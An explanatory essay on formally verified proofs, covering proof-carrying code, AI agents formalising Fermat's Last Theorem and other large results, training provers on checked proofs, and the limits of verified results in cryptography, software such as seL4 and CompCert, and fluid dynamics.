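The guides to Alpöge's proof are for people. An AI system doesn't need such a guide to run a checker on a formal proof, build on the theorem or train on the proof's steps.

### Accepting a result from a stranger

Computer scientists worked out in the 1990s how to use proofs that no person reads. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, asked how an operating system could safely run a program from a source it had no reason to trust. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), applied the answer more widely. A digital signature shows who wrote a program, but even trusted authors make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. Keeping the program isolated while it runs is safer but slow. Necula's method instead makes the author do the hard work in advance:

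1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It lists the permitted operations, what must be true before each one, what the program may assume when it starts and what it must guarantee when it finishes.
2. The author writes the program and states, for each loop, a fact that stays true every time round.
3. An algorithm works through the program and produces a single formula, the verification condition. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
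4. The author proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
5. The receiver computes the formula again from the program that arrived, and checks the proof against it.
6. If the proof passes, the receiver can run the program as often as it likes, at full speed, with no further checks.

Suppose a program receives the address of two whole numbers stored side by side, reads both and returns their sum. The policy allows a program to read only addresses known to be readable, so the formula is roughly "if the program starts with the address of a pair of whole numbers, then that address and the next are readable, and the sum of their contents is a whole number." The policy's rules about pairs prove this in a few steps. If someone alters the program on the way so that it also reads a third address, the receiver's formula will require that address to be readable too. Nothing in the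 policy implies that, so the proof fails. Necula points out that tampering usually makes the proof fail, and that an altered program that does pass is still safe.

The guarantee covers only what the policy requires. Necula's main example is a hand-optimised program that adds up the numbers in a list. His policy requires it to read only permitted memory and return a whole number, so a program that returned 7 for every list would pass. The guarantee also depends on the receiver's checker, which may have bugs like the one Trail of Bits found in Lean.

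AI systems that exchange mathematical results are in the same position as Necula's receiver. A language model can write a convincing but wrong argument as easily as a right one, and an agent that had to work out every claim again would gain nothing from other agents' work. With a formal proof, it doesn't matter whether the author was careful, careless or hostile. Checking a proof, even one as long as Alpöge's, also takes far less work than finding it. Sometimes the author and the receiver are the same system. Anthropic reports that Claude, while working on new results, seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it might run a numerical simulation.

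### Dividing up a proof

Once agents can accept each other's results, they can divide up a proof too long for any one of them. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September 2026, shows that this takes more than a proof checker. In the first, failed attempts, the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trouble in other long formalisations, where statements drift, dependencies become tangled and a repair in one place damages work far away.

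The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform that grew out of DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University. In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019 to explain how the platform works. Huang proved that if you choose more than half the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, at least one chosen corner has √*n* or more chosen neighbours. On an ordinary cube, any five corners include one with at least two neighbours among the five.

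Huang's proof needs three lemmas about matrices, which here are square tables of numbers. Each matrix has eigenvalues, numbers that measure how strongly it stretches space in particular directions.

- A certain matrix of 0s, 1s and −1s records which corners of the cube are neighbours. Half its eigenvalues are √*n* and the other half are −√*n*.
- If one keeps only the rows and columns for the chosen corners, more than half of them, the smaller matrix still has an eigenvalue of at least √*n*. This follows from a general theorem of Cauchy's.
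- Some chosen corner has at least as many chosen neighbours as the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix.

The theorem follows from the lemmas by a short argument. On Prove2Me, an agent can submit that argument before anyone has proved the lemmas. Lean confirms that the lemmas imply the theorem, and each lemma becomes a separate task that another agent can take on without reading the rest of the proof. When agents have proved all the lemmas, the platform marks the theorem as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after submission, so later changes can't invalidate the proofs that cite it.

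This arrangement also saves computing time. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file forces Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, even if only a proof changed. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so agents can rewrite a proof without making Lean recompile the files that rely on its statement.

Between 7 and 17 August 2026, dozens of Claude agents proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform, and the finished proof uses 29,511 of them. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, or word fragments. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the goal, occasionally commented on priorities and contributed no other mathematics or Lean code during the run. The agents did build on human work, following a published exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument and adapting 106 files from earlier formalisation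 projects.

The agents also checked each other's mathematics before trying to prove it, and caught several false statements early. On the third day, Claude was planning a proof that assumed the fractions in certain power series had bounded denominators. After another agent objected, Claude worked through an example in which the denominators grow without limit, and dropped the plan.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says the result teaches us nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. By November, a new run had taken 30 hours, about a ninth of the original time, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable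 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents with general-purpose tools and a shared database. The larger team and the newer model could each explain the speed. The agents no longer needed a platform built for mathematics, but they still worked from the shared database.

Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is even larger. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 2.05 million declarations (named definitions and theorems) and 100 milestones. The agents started from a blueprint the team gave them.

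Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published one. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a published argument had a problem and the team took a different approach. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* instead counts 96 errors in 47 papers, all minor and correctable. Unlike the human specialists, the agents could divide the work without trusting one another, because Lean checked every step where one part relied on another.

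Lean cannot detect that a team has chosen the wrong lemmas, though. Chen and colleagues describe agents that state the same lemma in incompatible ways, so nobody can combine their work. In the project on Huang's theorem, one agent built an argument on a lemma that another agent then disproved. The lemma lacked a boundary condition, and the corrected version completed that part of the proof. A proved statement can also differ in meaning from the source text. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the statements that AI had proved were faithful to the original.

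The main harm from a badly stated lemma inside a proof is wasted effort, because the kernel accepts the final theorem only if the lemmas imply it. Prove2Me therefore asks people to review only the main goal, its definitions and the milestones. Another AI agent translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original wording, so that a reviewer who can't read Lean can compare the translation with the original.

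The approach may also be cheap. Six agents running on two consumer subscriptions, at a cost of roughly $400, used the Prove2Me platform to formalise a textbook in 13 days, writing 151,000 lines. An earlier project used 30,000 agents and an estimated $100,000 to formalise a different textbook in a week, writing 130,000 lines. Chen and colleagues caution that the books, models and ways of counting costs all differ, so the comparison can't show how much the platform contributed.

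### Whether machines reuse machine-written lemmas

A lemma that helps to finish one proof becomes part of a library only if later proofs use it too. Early measurements of this reuse were discouraging. In 2023 Wang, Xin and colleagues built LEGO-Prover, a system in which a language model wrote proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle and saved useful lemmas for later. It collected more than 20,000 lemmas, and the team reported that adding them raised the system's success rate on school and olympiad problems from 47.1% to 50.4%.

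Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, found that LEGO-Prover hardly ever reused those lemmas in its later proofs. They attributed the improvement mainly to the model's chances to correct its own mistakes. In a follow-up study, they found that LEGO-Prover had no advantage over simply asking the model for a proof when both methods had the same computing budget.

This is good evidence that a collection of true lemmas isn't automatically a useful library. It is weaker evidence about current systems, because the models were much less capable. Competition problems also have little in common with one another, so they offer fewer opportunities for reuse than a single long proof does.

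The Fermat proof offers mixed evidence of reuse. It contains 29,511 shared theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas that belong to individual proof files, so about 95% of the results the agents proved served only the file they were in. But the agents also kept around 700,000 lines of machine-written code from failed attempts, about 7% of the final proof excluding automatically generated boilerplate. Neither figure shows how many proofs cite a typical shared theorem, which would be the best measure of reuse.

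The agents also proved several deep theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires. This is a sensible way to finish one proof, but someone who needs the general theorem will have to start again, as with many of the lemmas in Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. Anthropic acknowledges that the code is not in a form Mathlib would accept. But after reviewing it, Buzzard concluded that AI formalisations are now robust enough for others to build on.

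Axiom's use of definitions from Tau Ceti is the one clear case of reuse between projects, but Tau Ceti was planned as a library from the start. Prove2Me tries to encourage reuse by requiring its agents to search for an existing theorem before adding a new one, and by giving contributors credit when other proofs import their statements. Chen and colleagues don't report how often reuse happens.

Good lemmas ought to shorten a machine's search for a proof, as they do a person's. Suppose a proof needs twelve steps, with ten plausible moves at each. A blind search would have to try up to a trillion sequences (10¹²). If two well-chosen lemmas split the proof into three parts of four steps each, the maximum falls to 30,000 (3 × 10⁴). This saving depends on knowing which two lemmas to aim for.

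Logicians have proved that some theorems depend on lemmas far more heavily than this. In a standard system of logic, any proof can be rewritten without lemmas. But in 1979 Vladimir Orevkov and Richard Statman independently found families of theorems that have short proofs with lemmas, while the length of their proofs without lemmas grows like a tower of powers, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, with the tower getting taller from one theorem to the next. A tower of five 2s is already a number with almost 20,000 digits. No computer could write out a proof that long, so machines need lemmas for these theorems as much as people do.

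An experiment with computer programs illustrates the benefit of well-chosen concepts. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) built DreamCoder, which solves small programming tasks, looks for patterns that its solutions share and turns them into named routines for later tasks. With its learned routines, it found a list-sorting program within minutes. The team estimated that a brute-force search for the same program, written in the original basic instructions, would take more than 10⁷² years. DreamCoder kept routines that made its existing solutions shorter, whereas LEGO-Prover saved lemmas that seemed likely to be useful.

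### Training on checked proofs

AI developers can use a proof even if no later proof cites it. A model tries to prove many formal statements, usually several times each, and the proof checker rejects most of the attempts. The developers train the model on the ones that pass, which makes it more likely to take similar steps again, and then repeat the process. If the model can prove a statement once in 200 attempts, a thousand attempts will yield about five correct proofs to learn from, and nobody has to read them. If it never succeeds, it learns nothing from that statement, so developers need a large supply of problems it can solve only occasionally.

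Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known example. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, November 2025). They had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one by a step-by-step search like the one DeepMind had used for chess, with a small penalty for every step to favour short proofs. Many of the translations were inaccurate, which would be a serious fault in a published theorem but does little harm in training, because the system can still practise on a mistranslated problem.

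For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated a huge number of variants of each problem and trained on them for up to three days. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and their combined score was equivalent to a silver medal.

AlphaGeometry 2 belongs to a line of systems that learned from problems without human solutions. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, explain how the original AlphaGeometry got its training data. A program generated random geometric figures, derived everything it could about them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on, which gave a problem and its proof. A language model trained on these proofs learned to suggest points to add to a figure, which is often the step that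 requires ingenuity. But a later system, HAGeo, also reached gold-medal level by using fixed rules to add points such as midpoints and intersections, so training was not essential for this kind of problem.

Self-play goes further by letting the system set its own problems as it improves. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained one model both to propose new Lean statements and to prove them. The model was rewarded for proposing statements it could prove only occasionally, so the problems got harder as it got better at proving. The system eventually proved more than a quarter of the statements in a large benchmark, compared with about 13% for earlier work that trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems.

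Careful training can also make up for size. Goedel-Prover-V2, from a team led by Princeton University, trained on synthetic problems of increasing difficulty and learned to use Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs. Its small version did better than a rival 80 times its size on a set of school and olympiad problems when both had the same number of attempts. Princeton University's talk abstract *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?* presents this system as evidence that AI can improve itself beyond its human training data, but also warns of important hurdles. In 2026 general-purpose models took over much of the work that systems like AlphaProof had pioneered. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, came from a general-purpose research model rather than a specialised prover.

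Shorter proofs seem to make better training data. ProofOptimizer reports that provers trained on shortened proofs did better than provers trained on the original versions. A likely reason is that a model trained on proofs full of detours learns to write detours. This benefit doesn't depend on human readers, though the evidence comes from a single team's experiments.

It is less clear how far the gains carry over beyond mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. The team then trained one model on mathematics alone. It often lost general abilities when it learned by imitating worked solutions, but its gains carried over well to other subjects when it learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers.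 Training on checked proofs can use either method, since a model can imitate accepted proofs or receive rewards for its own attempts. But the study used problems with final answers rather than Lean proofs, so it is only indirect evidence about formal proof.

### AI systems as the audience

Borretti thinks these uses will eventually be the only ones that matter. In his view, people who insist that somebody must understand AI's results are mistaken, because the audience will be AI systems, which will use new mathematics to do science and then use the science to do engineering. He predicts that firms that keep people involved so that someone understands the results will lose to firms that don't. He rejects the comparison with chess, which people still play although computers are better at it, because mathematics, unlike chess, has uses outside itself. He says he states his predictions as certainties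 only for simplicity. He thinks the best objection is that AI's progress may not extend to subjects where no program can check the answers.

His description already fits the inside of a large formal proof. Reading the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof at ten minutes each would take a person about two and a half years of full-time work, while the agents wrote, checked and used them all in 11 days. Waiting for human readers would have slowed the agents greatly and added little to anyone's confidence in the final theorem.

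Borretti goes too far in treating human involvement as all or nothing. On Prove2Me, a person has to confirm every statement in the core of a project, one at a time, before agents start work. The four projects that Chen and colleagues list still took only 7 to 16 days. A firm that skipped this step would save little time and risk spending its whole budget on the wrong theorem. Borretti could answer that AI will also get better at choosing and stating problems. It may, but people set the goals of both the Fermat and finite-groups projects.

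An audience of AI systems would also need more than correct theorems. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, illustrate this with a procedure that joins true propositions in pairs with "and", then repeats the process on the results. Starting from ten propositions, it produces about 100 new ones in the first round and about 10¹⁶ in the fourth. A checker would accept them all, but none would be worth storing. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that an AI system could rank its theorems by how much they shorten the proofs of other theorems. This needs no human judge and resembles the way DreamCoder chose its routines.

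AI systems therefore need structure as well as correctness, at least for long proofs. They have to identify which statements depend on which, and they need lemmas general enough to reuse. The Fermat project is the best practical evidence, since Claude's early attempts failed even though it had a working proof checker. The project wasn't a controlled experiment, but the agents had trouble keeping track of the work, and checking each proof could not solve that problem.

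Much of the structure that helps machines is currently readable by people, but it does not have to be. Prove2Me requires every theorem to have a description in ordinary language, and its search tool uses these descriptions to find theorems. Anthropic credits the descriptions with simplifying the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They work well because today's models learned mathematics largely from human writing. If agents find a faster way to search, only people will have a reason to want the descriptions.

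## How verified results apply in the world

An AI agent that cites a lemma in a Lean proof must also prove that the lemma's assumptions hold there, and Lean rejects the step if it hasn't. Anyone who applies a theorem to a program, a machine or a river must also show that the theorem's assumptions hold, usually without software that can check this.

Most theorems have the form "for every *x*, if *A*(*x*) then *C*(*x*)". To use one, a person has to know what it states and show that *A* is true of the case at hand. Reading the proof doesn't help with the second step. Hales's theorem, for example, is that equal balls can fill at most about 74% of space. A fruit seller who wants to apply it to oranges has to check that they are round and all the same size, which can't be learned from the proof. The theorem doesn't cover stretched or squashed balls, which can fill about 77% of space in arrangements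 that Aleksandar Donev and colleagues described in 2004.

In mathematics and computing, people can often prove that a result's assumptions hold. For a machine, they can prove some of the assumptions and have to test or measure the rest. In nature they can only measure, and the assumptions are usually only approximately true.

### A guarantee for Miller's primality test

To make a key for RSA, a common encryption method, a program draws large random odd numbers until it finds two primes. Programmers can already estimate how many draws this takes from the prime number theorem, which Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896. About one in 710 numbers with 1,024 binary digits is prime, so a program must try about 355 odd ones for each prime. Sophie Schmieg discusses this use of the theorem in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), and gives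 "nothing at all" as her short answer to what Alpöge's proof means for cryptography.

In theory, the proof does matter to the step where the program tests whether a number is prime. Gary Miller published a fast way to do this in 1976. To test 561, his method subtracts 1 and halves the result until it is odd, which gives 560 = 16 × 35. It then takes a base, say 2, and finds the remainder when 2³⁵ is divided by 561. It squares that remainder four times, dividing by 561 and keeping only the remainder each time. The five remainders are 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1.

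If 561 were prime, the last number in the list would be 1, and the first 1 would come either at the start or right after 560, because for a prime *n*, only 1 and *n* − 1 leave a remainder of 1 when squared and divided by *n*. Here the first 1 follows 67, so 561 is not prime. The test shows this without finding the factors, which are 3, 11 and 17.

Some composite numbers pass with certain bases. For example, 2,047 is 23 × 89, yet it passes with base 2. It fails with base 3. In 1990 Eric Bach proved that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, any number *n* that passes with every base up to 2(ln *n*)² is prime.

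That hypothesis concerns Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are versions of ζ in which each term has a weight that depends on a remainder. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of division by 4. Numbers with remainder 1 get the weight +1, those with remainder 3 get −1 and even numbers get 0, so the sum becomes 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. The bases with which a composite *n* passes the test all lie in a set that is closed under multiplication and leaves out at least half the possible bases. For any such set, there is a Dirichlet *L*-function that is not essentially ζ and whose weights are 1 on the whole set. If its zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, some number no larger than Bach's bound has a weight other than 1. That number lies outside the set, so using it as a base shows that *n* is composite.

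This guarantee depends on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, not just the hypothesis for ζ. According to Naru News, the groups behind Lean and Mathlib had certified only the ζ case of Alpöge's result by 26 November, but Rubinstein's checks also covered the generalised version. When he checked Sernau's compact edition, he compared all five theorems with a separate file of statements, and six kernels accepted the proofs. Miller's test therefore no longer depends on an unproved hypothesis.

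Programmers have little reason to change what they do, though. For a number with 1,024 binary digits, ln *n* is about 710, so Bach's bound is about a million bases. In 1980 Michael Rabin proved, without relying on any unproved hypothesis, that a composite number passes the test for at most a quarter of all bases. The probability that a given composite passes for forty randomly chosen bases is therefore below one in 10²⁴. Testing every base up to Bach's bound gives a certain answer, but it takes about 25,000 times as much work to remove a risk much smaller than that of a hardware fault.

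In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena had already published a fast method that is certain to be right, the AKS test, which relies on neither chance nor an unproved hypothesis. Miller's test is faster. With the best methods of arithmetic, doubling the number of digits makes it take about 16 times as long, compared with about 64 times for the best version of AKS. This improvement is an advance in the theory of algorithms, but programmers hardly used AKS either, because random testing was already so good.

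When primality tests have failed in practice, the theorems behind them have still been correct. *Prime and Prejudice* (2018), by Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, examined the tests in widely used encryption libraries. By default, OpenSSL tried only a few bases, which is enough for a number drawn at random because most composite numbers fail with almost every base. But software sometimes has to test a number supplied by a stranger. Albrecht and colleagues constructed composite numbers that OpenSSL declared prime one time in 16, although its advertised error rate was one in 2⁸⁰. The mathematics behind that rate was sound, but it applied only if nobody had chosen the number to deceive the test.

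### Which conditional theorems benefit

Mathematicians have proved many other theorems by assuming some version of the Riemann hypothesis. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* reports that Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told Al Jazeera there were hundreds of them. Such a theorem becomes unconditional only if Alpöge proved the version it assumes, or a version that implies that one.

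Some theorems remain conditional because they assume the Riemann hypothesis for functions other than ζ. The decimal expansion of 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, which repeats every six digits. For a prime *p*, the repeating block of 1/*p* has at most *p* − 1 digits, and 7, 17, 19 and 23 reach this maximum. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that infinitely many primes reach it, but he assumed the Riemann hypothesis for the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number systems, which are relatives of ζ. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, a page of formal statements, treats this as a separate hypothesis. It leaves the hypothesis unstated because Mathlib's current definition of these functions would give them zeros they don't have. Hooley's theorem is still conditional, even though newspapers reported that "the Riemann hypothesis" had been proved.

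### A faster algorithm that saves almost no time

A conditional theorem can also lose its assumption because somebody refutes it. This happened in October 2026 to an assumption about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to 0. The list −7, 1, 2, 5, 9 has three such numbers, since −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. For decades nobody could lower the exponent, and computer scientists came to assume this was impossible. They then proved that if 3SUM is this hard, many other problems must be hard too.

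Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the assumption with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. For a list of *n* whole numbers that are not too large compared with *n*, it takes on the order of *n*^1.9992 steps. The old hardness theorems are still valid, but because their assumption is false, they no longer give any reason to think the other problems are hard. Their proofs have instead become useful for finding faster algorithms. Each proof that a problem was as hard as 3SUM described how to turn any case of 3SUM into cases of that problem. A faster algorithm for that problem therefore gives a faster one for 3SUM, which is how Alman and Vassilevska Williams got their result.

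Someone who wants to sort through real data gains almost nothing. The new method's advantage over the old one is a factor of *n*^0.0008. For a billion numbers, that is

(10⁹)^0.0008 = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017

so the new method would take about 1.6% less time. To halve the time, the list would need around 10³⁷⁶ numbers, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even these figures are too favourable. The theorem gives the number of steps only up to a constant factor, and if each step of the new method cost just 2% more, it would be slower for a billion numbers.

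The algorithm's conditions are far from ordinary use. At its core, it multiplies a tall, thin table of numbers with *N* rows and *D* columns by a short, wide one, but calculates only selected entries of the answer. The main version of the theorem requires *N* to be at least *D*¹⁸, so a table with ten columns would need at least 10¹⁸ rows. A more general version allows ten columns with about 200 million rows, but guarantees a smaller saving.

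The result was meant to show whether the exponent could fall at all, so none of this is a defect in it. Later algorithms may lower the exponent further. "Lean has verified a faster algorithm for 3SUM" is true, but a programmer who installed the algorithm for that reason would not get the speedup they expected.

### Verified software

Proofs about software also depend on assumptions outside mathematics, because a program runs on a physical machine. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that shares out memory and processor time and keeps programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described its proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, then used Isabelle to prove that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code never do anything the specification forbids. If the proof's assumptions hold, the code can't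 crash, write past the end of a block of memory or get stuck in an endless loop. The project took about 20 person-years and produced some 200,000 lines of proof. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the verification found another 144.

Klein and colleagues stated that they had assumed the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the startup code, and the hardware were correct. Researchers have since removed some of these assumptions. For certain ARM processors, they proved that the compiled program matches the C code, so users of that version no longer have to trust the compiler. Other assumptions are harder to remove. The proof assumes that memory keeps the values a program stores in it, but in 2014 researchers showed that on many ordinary memory chips, reading one row of cells often enough can flip bits in the next, a fault now known as Rowhammer.

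A later proof showed that seL4, if set up correctly, stops one program from learning another's secrets through any channel that the specification describes, but the specification leaves out timing. In *The Last Mile* (2014), Cock, Ge and colleagues measured how much information could still leak that way. Two programs that share a processor also share its cache, a small store of recently used data, so one program can tell from the speed of its own work which parts of the cache the other has been using. This doesn't contradict the proof, whose developers had said that it did not cover timing. But a user who had heard only that seL4 was "proved secure" could have wrongly assumed that it prevented these leaks.

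A mistake in a compiler can introduce a bug into a correct program. CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in Coq, and its main theorem is that the compiled program does only what the source program permits. The theorem assumes that the source program avoids operations for which C defines no result, such as dividing by zero, and that the formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions are accurate. It does not cover the tools that turn those instructions into a finished file.

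Yang, Chen and colleagues tested these boundaries in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) by generating random C programs, compiling each with several compilers and looking for differences in the results. They found more than 325 bugs. The unverified compilers had errors throughout, including in the stages that rearrange code to make it faster. After about six years of processor time, the team had found no such errors in the verified stages of CompCert.

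They did find errors around those stages. Some were in the part that first reads the source code, which no proof covered at the time. Another came from the description of the PowerPC processor. One kind of instruction has only 16 bits for a certain number, but the description left out this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction that doesn't exist, which the next tool in the chain rejected. Leroy's proof held for the processor as described, which differed slightly from the real one.

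In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems that spread work over several computers. All of the bugs came from false assumptions about things outside the proofs, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

These studies are good evidence that verification works, because the proved parts were much more reliable than ordinary software. They also show where to look for the remaining errors. Yang and colleagues found the PowerPC mistake by running the compiler and checking its output, and didn't need to follow Leroy's proof.

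### When AI writes the software proofs

The human labour required used to limit formal verification to a few small, critical programs. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took 40 hours. He assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would take 132,800 hours to formalise, whereas OpenAI's agents took 17 hours. The comparison is loose because it sets one person's working hours against the running time of a large computer system, but the change is still enormous. Cook expects it to spread to security policies, financial contracts and critical algorithms, which he considers easier to verify than research mathematics.

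One early case is a Lean version of zlib, a file-compression library used on a huge number of devices. AI agents wrote the Lean version in 2026 and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Kiran Gopinathan then had another AI agent attack the program with more than 100 million generated inputs, none of which exposed a memory error in the program's own code. But the part that reads archive files had no proof, and a malicious archive could make the program try to allocate so much memory that it crashed. Lean's runtime, which the verified code depends on, also had a memory error. The AI-written proof had the same strengths and weaknesses as the human-written proofs for seL4 and CompCert.

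A checker that rejected every proof would also satisfy the soundness theorem of con-leche, the proof checker that Claude wrote, much as a program that returned 7 for every list would satisfy Necula's policy. Users had to run con-leche to find out whether it was useful to them.

If AI greatly reduces the work of proving programs correct, developers can verify parts that did not justify 20 person-years of effort, such as the archive reader. Some things will still be outside the proof, because programs have to interact with a processor, a network or a person.

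### Infinite speed and real water

In nature nobody writes the specification. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, with that density set to 1, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

Here u is the velocity at each point and p is the pressure. The left side is the acceleration of the fluid as it moves. The right side consists of the push of the pressure, the smoothing effect of the viscosity ν, and any outside force f. A second equation, ∇ · u = 0, means that the fluid can't be compressed. *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* (Freiberger, 2026) mentions weather forecasting and aircraft design among the equations' uses.

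OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a smooth force can make a fluid that starts at rest reach unlimited speeds within a finite time, while its total energy stays finite. The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inward and gets longer and thinner. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become huge near the end, but they almost cancel, and the small remainder is the force.

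No real fluid can do this. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, so one could zoom in forever and still find fluid, but Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* points out that real fluids are made of atoms and molecules.

The difference shows in the later proof by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) describes their strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They calculated an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. As a simplified example, suppose each repetition is half the size of the last. The form of the equations then makes it move twice as fast and last a quarter as long. If the first lasts one second,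 all of them together last 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds. The speed doubles infinitely many times in that period, so it grows without limit.

If the pattern starts in water, one centimetre across and moving at one centimetre per second, then after 18 halvings it would be moving at about 2,600 metres per second, well above the speed of sound in water. Water is noticeably compressible at such speeds, so the second equation would already have failed. The theorem needs infinitely many halvings, but after 25 the pattern would be about as wide as a water molecule and could not keep shrinking.

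The theorem still implies a limit on how well the equations describe real fluids. If a fluid obeyed the equations exactly under OpenAI's force, its speed would grow without limit. No real fluid's speed does that, so a real fluid under that force would have to stop obeying the equations before the critical moment. Physicists had long expected the equations to fail at extreme speeds and tiny scales. Horace Lamb wrote in his 1879 textbook, which Gamburd quotes, that when the formulas give an impossible motion, either "the fluid parts asunder" or a surface of discontinuity forms, and the conditions of the problem change entirely. The new result is that the equations can reach such a point from smooth starting conditions under a smooth force.

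Another model is needed to describe what happens next. Engineers already have equations for compressible fluids, for liquids that tear open into vapour and for thin gases, so OpenAI skips several steps when it writes that one would then need to track each particle individually. Choosing among these equations takes measurements and physical judgement, which no proof about the original equations can replace.

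Weather forecasts and aircraft designs are no less reliable than they were before September. Forecasters solve approximate versions of the equations on a grid whose cells are often kilometres wide, and they trust the results because they have compared them with the actual weather for decades. The theorem shows that a disastrous force exists, but it does not show that anything in the atmosphere or around a wing produces it.

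### When understanding the proof helps

Jun-Yong Park, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, thinks such gaps are the reason to keep paying people to understand proofs. In *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), he writes that when a bridge falls down, people ask "what did the model leave out?" rather than whether the certificate was valid. He wants governments to fund public offices where mathematicians examine machine-generated reasoning in infrastructure, medicine and finance, much as investigators examine air accidents.

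He is right about where failures come from, but the cases above support only part of his conclusion. The people who found the flaws around CompCert and seL4 knew a lot about compilers, caches and attackers. Knowing why the theorems held would rarely have helped them, because the flaws were in things the proofs did not cover. An assurance office would therefore need engineers at least as much as mathematicians.

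Understanding a proof does help when its assumptions only nearly hold. A pencil balanced exactly on its point will stay upright, and a marble at rest at the bottom of a bowl will stay there. As theorems in mechanics, the two look alike, but the slightest tilt topples the pencil, while a marble slightly off centre rolls back. Someone who knows why each theorem is true can see this difference. Similarly, a person who understood OpenAI's vortex might be able to say whether it would survive a slightly different force. Its relevance to any experiment depends on this, and the theorem alone doesn't cover such forces. Someone could instead state the vortex's survival as a separate theorem and have an AI system prove it, but they would first have to realise that the question matters.

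Understanding a result also helps people adapt it to assumptions that its discoverer didn't consider. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe how they worked to understand Claude's algorithm, then simplified, strengthened and extended it. They had once tried something similar and failed. The usual identities for fast matrix multiplication mix the entries together too thoroughly to skip the unwanted ones, but an older identity, found by Arnold Schönhage, leaves enough of them separate. Knowing that this identity made the algorithm work, they could look for other problems it would fit. They extended the algorithm from whole numbers to real numbers, and to comparing two branching structures, as biologists do with RNA molecules.

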